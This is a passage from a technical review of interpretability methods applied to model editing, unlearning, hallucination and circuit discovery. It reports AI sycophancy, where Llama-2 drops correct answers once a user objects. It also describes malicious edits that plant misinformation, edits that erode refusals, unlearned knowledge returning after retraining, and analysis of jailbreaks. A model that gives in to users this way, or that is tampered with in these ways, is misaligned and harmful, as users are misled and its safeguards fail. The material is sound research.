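If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work better in a layer with a large tracing effect for that fact. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, which could hide the lack of such a relationship. Hase and colleagues checked it fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J already knew. For each one they measured the tracing effect at a layer and then how well ROME inserted a false answer there:

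rewrite score = (new answer's probability after editing − its probability before) ÷ (1 − its probability before)

At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, meaning edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Many facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, although both methods work well within that range. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

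Most of the 94.7% of variance explained must come from ROME's poor results at the last layer tested, because its average score was above 96% at every other layer. Since nearly all the other edits succeeded, tracing also had little left to explain. But that can't account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five kinds of edit. The layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The researchers reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other measures of success.

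One kind of edit erased a fact instead of replacing it, which is closer to what a safety team would want to do with dangerous knowledge, but tracing was no more useful there. The most favourable case for tracing was a variant called Fact Forcing, in which researchers add noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and then change the weights so that the model still gives the right answer. This has little practical value, but it is as close to causal tracing as an edit can get. Tracing results were related to edit success in this case, and explained about 3 additional percentage points of the variance when the researchers edited by fine-tuning. Even so, choosing the same early or middle MLP layer for every fact worked better than following the tracing results.

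Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a normal run. Editing requires knowing where a change to the weights will alter the answer, which can be somewhere else. Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers is compatible with this. But if any of those layers can hold any fact, a successful edit in one of them is poor evidence that the model had stored the fact there before the edit.

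### What editing owes to the findings

Editing methods took more than the choice of layer from interpretability research. Causal tracing also pointed to the last token of the subject, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens. The memory view shaped the edit itself, which uses a key for the subject, a value for the new information and a matrix that connects them. In the mass-editing paper, Meng and colleagues say that they concentrated on MLP layers because of observations by Geva and colleagues, which is clear reuse of a finding. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) say that the memory view inspired most editing methods to change these layers. The memory view could therefore guide editor design even though tracing fails to show which layer suits a given fact.

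ROME depends less on Geva and colleagues' work than this suggests, though. Its algebra goes back to work by Kohonen and by Anderson in 1972, and Bau and colleagues had used the idea in 2020 to edit an image-generating network. David Bau later co-wrote the ROME paper, which notes that treating the whole matrix as a memory differs from Geva and colleagues' neuron-by-neuron account. Since tracing had independently implicated the MLP layers, the team might well have developed ROME without Geva and colleagues' 2020 paper.

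A successful edit is also only weak evidence for the memory view. As Meng and colleagues note, any matrix can act as a store of keys and values, so the formula can insert a new pair whether or not the model already used the matrix that way.

Later users of ROME often don't need the causal tracing or the theory behind it. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to change moral judgements in GPT-2 XL. It did no causal tracing and edited the layer that a software toolkit selects by default, so it reused the original finding only through that default setting.

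### Side effects and newer editors

A developer keeping a model up to date would need to edit it repeatedly, which turned out to be much harder than making one edit. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited facts in GPT-J one after another. As the edits accumulated, they increasingly affected other facts, and the model forgot some of the earlier edits. With MEMIT, the model forgot just over a third as many edits as with ROME, and a single edit was less likely to ruin it.

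Fang and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by removing the overlap between keys. They represent the knowledge worth preserving with the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, K₀. They then multiply each update, Δ, by a projection matrix, P, which removes every direction that those keys use. Since PK₀ = 0, the update has no effect on them:

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In practice the keys use nearly every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit also treats the least-used directions as unused, which makes the protection approximate. After 2,000 AlphaEdit edits, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one 98.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit also preserved answers about similar subjects better, scoring 67.9% to MEMIT's 51.6%, but the unedited model scored 89.5%.

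Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these main scores, then found that AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. For Gemma-2, they suspect an extra normalization step after the MLP layer, which would rescale the inserted value before it reaches the residual stream. If so, an editor based on one description of a transformer can fail on a model with a slightly different design.

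Suresh and Hariharan also found problems when they made more edits. After 5,000 edits, all four models they tested gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 48% to 49% of cases. GPT-J's score recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits, but they couldn't determine why. The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even when the probabilities of the new answers looked excellent. The researchers couldn't establish whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.

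Tests that only compare the probabilities of two answers can miss this kind of damage. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) let edited models write their own answers and had another language model grade them. They made 3,000 edits to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, using facts from the question-answering dataset ZsRE. They also tested the edited models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

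| Method | Edited facts answered correctly | MMLU | GSM8K | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 2.1% | 69.5% | 73.5% | none |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% | 9 h 27 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% | 7 h 19 min |
| Fine-tuning one layer chosen by trial and error | 69.5% | 69.5% | 75.5% | 22 min |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 4 min |

MEMIT effectively destroyed the model. CrispEdit, Ikram and colleagues' own method, avoids this without any theory of where facts are stored. It estimates how sharply the model's loss on ordinary text would rise if the weights moved in each direction, and allows changes only in directions where the loss stays nearly flat. But they applied it to five MLP layers, and to the same second matrix that ROME edits, so the memory view may still have some influence.

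The fine-tuning result is harder to reconcile with the idea that editing depends on locating facts. Researchers chose which layer to fine-tune by testing different options, and fine-tuning matched AlphaEdit on the edited facts without harming the model's general abilities. AlphaEdit did better than fine-tuning when the prompt lacked a question-and-answer format, with 48.1% of edited facts correct against 25.2%. CrispEdit scored 57.4%.

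An edited model may answer correctly without having learned the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated queries. If an edit makes "English" the answer to a question about someone's language, the model should not also answer "English" when the question is negated. The paper concludes from such tests that most of the measured success comes from shortcuts. ROME seems especially prone to this problem because its key represents only the subject, not the question.

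### Editing as a safety tool

Safety partly motivated this research from the start. Open Philanthropy supported both the ROME and MEMIT papers with an AI alignment grant. Orgad and colleagues consider targeted repairs to a model among the most actionable results of interpretability research, but describe them as "not yet fully practical".

The evidence that editing makes models safer still consists of demonstrations, mostly of edits to harmless facts. Ikram and colleagues mention removing unsafe behaviour as a use for editing, but their language-model experiments change facts. *CounterMoral* is closer to a safety application because it edits moral judgements, but its main experiments use GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019.

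Harmful behaviour may also be a poor fit for these methods. ROME and MEMIT change facts that consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. These edits work in only one direction, so "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" require separate changes. A tendency to deceive users has no single subject that could be used to calculate a key. Dangerous knowledge fits better, but a developer would have to change every association through which the model could reach it.

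Editing can also weaken safeguards. Suresh and Hariharan tested four models on XSTest, which mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B started with the best score, which held steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. A developer who checked only whether the model had learned the new facts could miss this decline.

The same methods can insert falsehoods, as every CounterFact experiment does on purpose. Meng and colleagues warned in both papers that malicious users could add misinformation to a model this way. ROME's simple update offers one defence because it leaves a recognizable mathematical pattern in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how investigators can use this pattern to identify the edited layer, and the edited weights to identify the kind of fact that changed. This could help people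 detect tampering, but it relies on knowing how ROME changes a matrix and would work even if the original account of where models store facts were wrong.

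## Factual recall: from the lookup stage to unlearning and hallucination control

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, which suggested that researchers did not understand well how a model arrives at a factual answer. This result prompted Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to ask how a model retrieves a fact rather than where it stores one. Guo and colleagues later used their answer to choose which layers to change when making a model forget, which is the clearest case in this literature of later work reusing a finding.

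### Lookup and extraction

Geva's team studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly. In a typical prompt, "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the answer is "Apple".

The first experiment blocked attention from the last position to the subject, over a window of several layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers. The last position therefore receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

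To see what the subject's vector contains by then, the team converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words and compared the top 50 with Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject:

attributes rate = top-50 tokens that occur in text about the subject ÷ 50

The rate climbed through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark", more than any one prompt would need. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position cut the rate by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%, which is the evidence for a lookup stage in those MLP layers.

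Extraction comes later and mostly involves attention. In 68.2% of prompts, the right answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads were selecting one fact from many.

Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer in 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. Some facts seem to be stored in attention heads too, so removing them from the MLP layers might not be enough.

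Later work complicated the account further. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe several separate mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. Some extraction heads fetch an athlete's sport even when the prompt calls for something else. The account may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLP layers in GPT-style models, but finds that facts are concentrated more in attention in Qwen models. A developer who applied the account to Qwen without checking could easily edit the wrong components.

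### Inside the lookup layers

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain the lookup stage neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football, and reduced the task to three steps. The first two layers combine the parts of a name at its last token, the next five MLP layers look up the athlete, and a few attention heads extract the sport. One head did most of the extraction, and when the team replaced everything from its layer onwards with a simple classifier built from its weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The model also looked up the sport when it saw just the name.

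The hard part was explaining how five MLP layers get from "Michael" and "Jordan" to basketball. Some part of the model has to respond to the combination of names, because simply adding up evidence from each name would tend to associate other Michaels and other Jordans with basketball too.

The Google DeepMind team tested whether individual neurons recognize a full name and output everything the model knows about that person. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. The team switched off neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him, but the effects on different facts were almost unrelated. The team also considered whether the first few layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, which later layers look up. A purely arbitrary code would contain no information about sport, but probes could read each athlete's sport with steadily increasing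 accuracy from the early layers on. The team did find a neuron that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, but it also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External links".

They gave up after six or seven person-months. They suspected that there may be little to find, because memorized facts follow no rule. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so there is no reason to expect training to produce a tidy algorithm. They recommended treating the early layers as a black box and studying how later layers use the results. Two years later, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear.

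The failure is important evidence against the hope of reverse-engineering a whole model, but it hindered reuse much less, because removing a fact at the lookup stage requires knowing which layers do the lookup, not how their neurons do it. Even so, a member of the team later wrote that few others had built on the analysis.

### Editing the lookup layers

Guo and colleagues are the main exception. For the athletes, their probes improved rapidly across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They chose the layers by hand, both here and for CounterFact. They also found attention heads that affected how the model represented the sport. Although this made their own results less clear, they left the heads out because the 2023 studies had attributed the lookup mainly to MLP layers.

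They then trained the chosen layers to give new answers. Every way of choosing components worked almost perfectly on the training prompts, so harder tests were needed to tell them apart. In the first, they gave 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport and asked about them in a multiple-choice format. Models with edited lookup layers chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in other ways.

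In the second test, the researchers retrained the edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and checked whether it also recovered the other half. It recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After the causal-tracing edits, probes could still predict the original sport from the early layers with nearly 100% accuracy, which suggests that these edits had mostly changed how the model reported facts it still looked up.

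A related experiment on making the model forget which athletes play basketball gives a better idea of how much the account of recall contributed.

| Components trained | Basketball facts still known, original prompt | Basketball facts still known, multiple choice | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
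| Chosen by attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |

The lookup layers did best on multiple choice, but training the whole model, which requires no interpretability, came much closer to them than either tracing method did. The same is true of retraining. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues describe the whole model, all the MLP layers and randomly chosen components as "competitive" with the lookup layers. The contrast between 63% and 20% therefore shows mainly that causal tracing is a bad way to choose components for this purpose. The lookup layers' advantage over training the whole model is smaller, and the best evidence for it is the multiple-choice result on individual athletes.

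The advantage also depended on the task. When the researchers changed every player of one sport to golf, most approaches did about equally well. Retraining could not distinguish these approaches, because a model that relearns basketball as the sport for half of the players will reasonably guess it for the rest. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7% of the facts, so the retraining test was informative only for the individual athletes.

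All of this work concerned sports and general trivia. Facts about which sport someone plays are short, separate and easy to score, whereas knowing how to make a weapon involves many connected facts and procedures. The edits were also not especially small, since the lookup layers for CounterFact contained about 1.1 billion parameters.

### When researchers know the right weights

The case for localized unlearning assumes that changing the weights that hold a fact works better than changing other weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions about invented authors. They first used each of three existing methods to choose 10% of the MLP value vectors to change. Choosing 10% at random gave a better balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge.

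This could simply have meant that the three methods looked in the wrong places. The team therefore created a case where they knew the right place:

1. They trained a model on the facts it should keep, allowing every weight to change.
2. They taught it the facts it would later have to forget, but allowed only a random 10% of the value vectors to change.
3. They made it forget those facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

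Knowing the right vectors made almost no difference. With four unlearning methods on both models, the gap was never statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3), and the wrong vectors sometimes did slightly better. A further experiment tested whether changing the vectors could reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the facts. Changing the wrong vectors worked about as well as changing the right ones. Hase and colleagues found something similar for editing.

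However, Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention, not whether forgetting in the lookup layers is harder to undo, which is the main claim for those layers. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) examined this in *LACUNA*, using models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They planted the personal details of invented people in chosen weights, then checked whether unlearning methods changed those weights. Their score is the probability that a random weight from the chosen set shows more sign of the edit than a random weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the three existing methods did meaningfully better than chance. The best was SimNPO, a training method with no localization step, which scored 0.515 yet suppressed the addresses almost as well as a simple method that was given the right weights.

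The difference appeared when the team retrained the models on other people's details and asked for each forgotten address 200 times. The method that was given the right weights leaked the fewest addresses. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which both try to locate knowledge before changing it, leaked many. For phone and driving licence numbers, though, SimNPO was just as resistant as that first method.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because Boglioni and colleagues tested whether forgetting lasts. But in their main comparison, the method that was given the right weights used a different training objective from its rivals. They also didn't test that method on random weights, the control that made Lee and colleagues' experiment convincing. Part of the method's resistance to retraining may therefore have come from something other than which weights it targeted.

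Neither study repeats Guo and colleagues' experiment. Both planted facts in randomly scattered weights, so there was no lookup stage to discover, and an interpretability researcher would have had great difficulty finding the right place. Two papers from September 2026 also suggest that location is only part of the problem. In a controlled experiment, *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) accurately identified where knowledge had been planted, but this did not predict which intervention would work better. The best choice of weights depended on the training objective and the type of data. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and unlearning algorithms, and found that models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

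Other teams have reused the methods of circuit research rather than the account of factual recall. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes one example, CLUE, a framework that finds one circuit for the knowledge to remove and another for the knowledge to keep, and uses both to decide what to change. A developer could use CLUE without accepting any of Geva et al.'s or Nanda et al.'s conclusions about factual recall.

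### Erasing whole concepts

The older idea that MLP layers act as memories has influenced unlearning more directly. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for individual MLP vectors that encode a concept, such as Harry Potter. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the concept while the model was running. Directly damaging the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder for an attacker to recover.

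One vector often contributes to several unrelated concepts, so damaging it can remove too much. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, addressed this with a method called PISCES. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so a sparse autoencoder trained to split the output into features can also split the vectors themselves. PISCES uses this in four steps:

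1. Convert every feature into a list of the words it promotes or suppresses, and select the features whose words belong to the concept. A person checks the selection.
2. Find the value vectors that contain those features most strongly.
3. Set the selected features in those vectors to negative values.
4. Rebuild the vectors and write them back into the model.

The team compared PISCES with two model editors and two unlearning methods on eleven concepts. One of the unlearning methods, RMU, trains a model so that its internal representations become useless for text on an unwanted topic. The other, ELM, trains a small addition to the model that changes its output on the topic. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are percentages of the original model's accuracy.

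| Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 65.4% |
| RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 93.2% |
| ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 103.1% |
| MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 100.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6% | 77.2% | 102.3% |

The retraining text covered the concept but left out the answers to the test questions, so a high score in the last column means that the knowledge was still in the model. PISCES and RMU were practically tied before retraining, and PISCES was clearly better afterwards, although most of the knowledge still returned. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the score recovered to 51.5% with PISCES and 79.4% with RMU. It recovered to only 52.1% with MEMIT, but MEMIT had also badly damaged the model's ability to write coherent answers.

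Gur-Arieh and colleagues say they focused on MLP layers because earlier research had shown that these act as memories. This is finding reuse, but of the general view of MLP layers rather than the staged account, since PISCES searches all the layers for relevant features instead of singling out the lookup stage. The sparse autoencoder and the word lists came from other lines of interpretability research. It is difficult to say how much each contributed to the improvement, because the experiments don't compare the method with a similar edit to attention heads. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues use PISCES as the example of concept erasure in the chapter on safety applications. Barez and Mor Geva worked on both papers.

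The evidence on hazardous subjects is thin and not very encouraging. The concepts included guns and uranium, but the questions tested general knowledge of a concept, not the ability to cause harm. PISCES did worse on uranium, among other cases, because the autoencoder had no clear feature for it. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) later compared the methods on eight concepts, including uranium and cannabis. On open-ended questions, Gemma answered 6.5% correctly after PISCES and 8.2% after RMU, while Llama answered 5.3% correctly after PISCES and 4.8% after RMU. PISCES therefore doesn't consistently suppress answers better than RMU, and the best argument for it remains its resistance to retraining.

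Li and colleagues designed RMU from the start to remove dangerous knowledge. They introduced it in 2024 with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. RMU requires access to a model's internal representations, but not an explanation of how the model recalls facts. The circuit research has so far added little for developers who only want to stop a model from answering dangerous questions.

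If developers remove dangerous text before training, they don't have to find where the model stores that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a model's training data, and the model then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. Filtering can't help with a model that has already been trained, and Boglioni and colleagues consider retraining on filtered data too expensive as a way to remove personal details. They suggest a compromise in which developers confine sensitive knowledge to chosen weights during training. Developers would then already know where to find it.

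### Names the model knows

When a model has never encountered a person's name, the lookup has no facts to extract, but the model may invent an answer anyway. In 2023, the Google DeepMind team noticed that early MLP layers produce larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones. They were testing their theory of arbitrary codes, which predicted no difference, and did not try to use the signal against hallucination.

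In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Nanda and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to whether a model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Strengthening these features could make a chat model refuse to answer questions about famous people, or invent details about people who don't exist. The features for unknown entities also weakened extraction heads' attention to the name. The team could interpret this effect because earlier work on the stages of factual recall had established what those heads do.

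In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs to trace how features affect one another. By default, the model responds that it can't answer, but features for familiar entities suppress this default. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model normally declined to answer, but when the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, it answered that he played chess. Lindsey's team suggest that some natural hallucinations occur the same way, when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the requested fact.

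These experiments show that the features influence whether a model answers, but neither study turned them into a working mitigation. It is easy to make a model more cautious if it can also refuse questions it could have answered correctly, so a useful intervention must reduce invented answers without losing many correct ones. It must also do this better than simpler measures, such as training a model to admit uncertainty. Gema and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their method based on retrieval heads, with mixed results. The features for known entities have yet to pass such a test, but they might be useful sooner as a warning that the model is about to answer a question about someone it doesn't recognize.

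## Patching and circuit discovery as tools in safety studies

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs belong to a family of techniques that grew out of path patching. Researchers tested many of these techniques on narrow tasks, especially indirect object identification (IOI). Safety teams have since applied them to sycophancy, biased classifiers and jailbreaks, mostly reusing the methods rather than the findings from the narrow tasks.

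### Automating the search for circuits

Finding the IOI circuit by hand took a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described the usual procedure as three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour, along with prompts and a metric to measure it. They decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or single neurons. Then they patch one part after another until they have removed as much as they can. The team, which included one of the researchers behind the IOI circuit, automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery):

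1. Start at the output and take one of the connections leading into it.
2. Replace the value that passes along this connection with its value from a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much the model's predictions change. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, remove the connection permanently.
4. Repeat this for every other connection, working back towards the input.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. In one run on indirect object identification (IOI), every head it kept belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. But it usually missed the negative name mover heads, because these make the model worse at the task. Its results also depended on how the researchers corrupted the input. In two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced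 activations with values from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

ACDC has to run the model again for each connection, which takes too long in a large model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating the effect of every connection at once. It calculates how steeply the metric rises or falls as each value changes, then assumes that this slope stays constant:

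estimated effect = slope of the metric × (corrupted value − clean value)

If the slope is −0.5 and the corrupted value is higher by 2, the estimate is a drop of 1. Estimating the effect of every connection takes a small, fixed number of passes through the model, however many connections it has. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, greater-than and a task about documenting Python functions. EAP recovered the hand-found circuits better on two of the three. The estimate can be badly wrong where the slope changes between the original and corrupted values, so a later version, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points.

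### IOI as a test case

All these comparisons treated the hand-found circuits as correct, though Conmy and colleagues warned that those circuits probably include some unnecessary connections and omit important ones. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) also found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning that it reproduced none of the model's performance. For greater-than, the figure was 51%. A circuit can evidently contain nearly all the right components and still lack an essential connection, so overlap with a hand-found circuit is a poor way to judge a circuit-discovery algorithm.

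Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measured faithfulness directly. They had each method propose circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and calculated how far each circuit was from matching the full model:

circuit-model distance = average of |1 − faithfulness| over all circuit sizes

They kept IOI and arithmetic because both were heavily studied, and added two kinds of multiple-choice question because few researchers had studied those. They worried that methods tuned repeatedly on the same tasks might work only on those tasks. GPT-2 Small, the model in which much of this work began, completed 92% of the IOI sentences correctly but answered only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions and 3% of the science questions correctly.

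| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | Simple multiple choice, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | too slow | too slow | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, main version | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG did best on average across the models and tasks. Exact patching, which the faster methods approximate, did much worse than EAP-IG on IOI in a small Qwen model, scoring 0.49 against 0.02 (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are missing. In Llama, the faster methods are close to perfect on IOI but noticeably worse on the science questions. Success on IOI is therefore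 weak evidence that a method will work on a harder behaviour.

A second part of MIB tests methods for finding where a model represents a step in its reasoning, such as carrying a one in addition. Suppose researchers run the model on 17 + 25 but copy in the supposed "carry" value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method found the place by training on examples of this kind. Features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the model's raw neurons. For IOI, MIB reuses the earlier circuit by testing these methods on the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified.

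Others have continued to reuse IOI as a test case. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) ran ACDC on IOI sentences to examine a new type of model, using a library that Miller and colleagues had released to make such searches faster. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a contest based on MIB, in which combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped locate circuits.

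### Attribution graphs

ACDC and EAP usually produce a list of heads and MLP layers, whose functions researchers still have to work out. Attribution graphs use features that are easier to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, a team at Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate a model's MLP layers. They replaced those layers with it and traced which features led to a particular output on a particular prompt. To keep the calculation simple, the method holds the attention patterns fixed. The graph therefore can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another, and explaining that made up most of the account of IOI.

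Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made circuit tracing available for popular open models. Interpreting the resulting graphs still takes a lot of work, because people have to group and label the features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) applied attribution graphs to 30 pairs of prompts, each with and without an attack. It reused the technique but no earlier circuit. One of its four measures, how much the attack rerouted paths in the first six layers, had a correlation of 0.46 with the attack's success, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. When the analysis covered 16 layers, two of the other measures agreed weakly or not at all with their earlier values. The paper attributes this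 to differences in how well the transcoders imitate each layer. The results are a lead for further research but are still some way from a working jailbreak detector.

### Training a few heads against sycophancy

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used path patching in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* to decide which parts of a model to train. They studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Llama-2-13B wrongly admitted a mistake almost every time it was told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and it gave up 81% of its correct answers.

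To find the heads responsible, the team compared an objection with a nearly identical sentence in which the user agrees. They replaced each head's output in the first case with its output in the second, and measured the change in the model's preference for "Apologies" over "Yes" as the first word of its reply. About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. Switching them off one after another lowered the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. The team then fine-tuned only the top 64 heads and compared the result with several alternatives.

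| Part of Llama-2-13B trained | Refused to apologize | Kept correct answers | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| All weights | 61.6% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 heads chosen by path patching | 71.9% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads | 60.1% | 74.1% | not tested |
| Small added matrices (LoRA) | 70.0% | 79.7% | 37.9% |
| LoRA on the 64 chosen heads | 86.3% | 86.2% | 36.9% |

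Tuning only the chosen heads worked better than full fine-tuning, especially in preserving the model's mathematics, but it also used twice as many training steps. Most of the improvement came from the training data. Tuning random heads raised the share of correct answers kept from 19% to 74%, and using path patching to choose the heads added another 13 percentage points. LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune cheaply without interpretability, was nearly as good at preventing apologies and slightly better at mathematics, but it kept fewer correct answers. Combining the two methods prevented the most apologies. Knowing which heads to tune therefore gave a moderate advantage.

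Chen and colleagues relied on path patching but not on any earlier circuit. They made minor use of one earlier finding, choosing not to train the MLP layers partly because Geva and colleagues had described these as a store of facts. When they also trained the most influential MLP layer, the model's accuracy before any objection fell from 47.0% to 43.6%, which fits that view.

### Removing unwanted cues from a classifier

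A classifier can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created an extreme case in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier, built on the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses using short professional biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, it identified the profession correctly only 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

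Their remedy, SHIFT, starts with a circuit made of SAE features:

1. Use a version of attribution patching to find the features that most affect the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person look at the text that activates each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features, and retrain the classifier on the original data if necessary.

The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as those that promote words associated with women. Switching these off raised accuracy to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93.1%. A classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never used, scored 93.0%. A rival interpretability method, which describes each biography by its similarity to a list of concepts, scored 83.3%.

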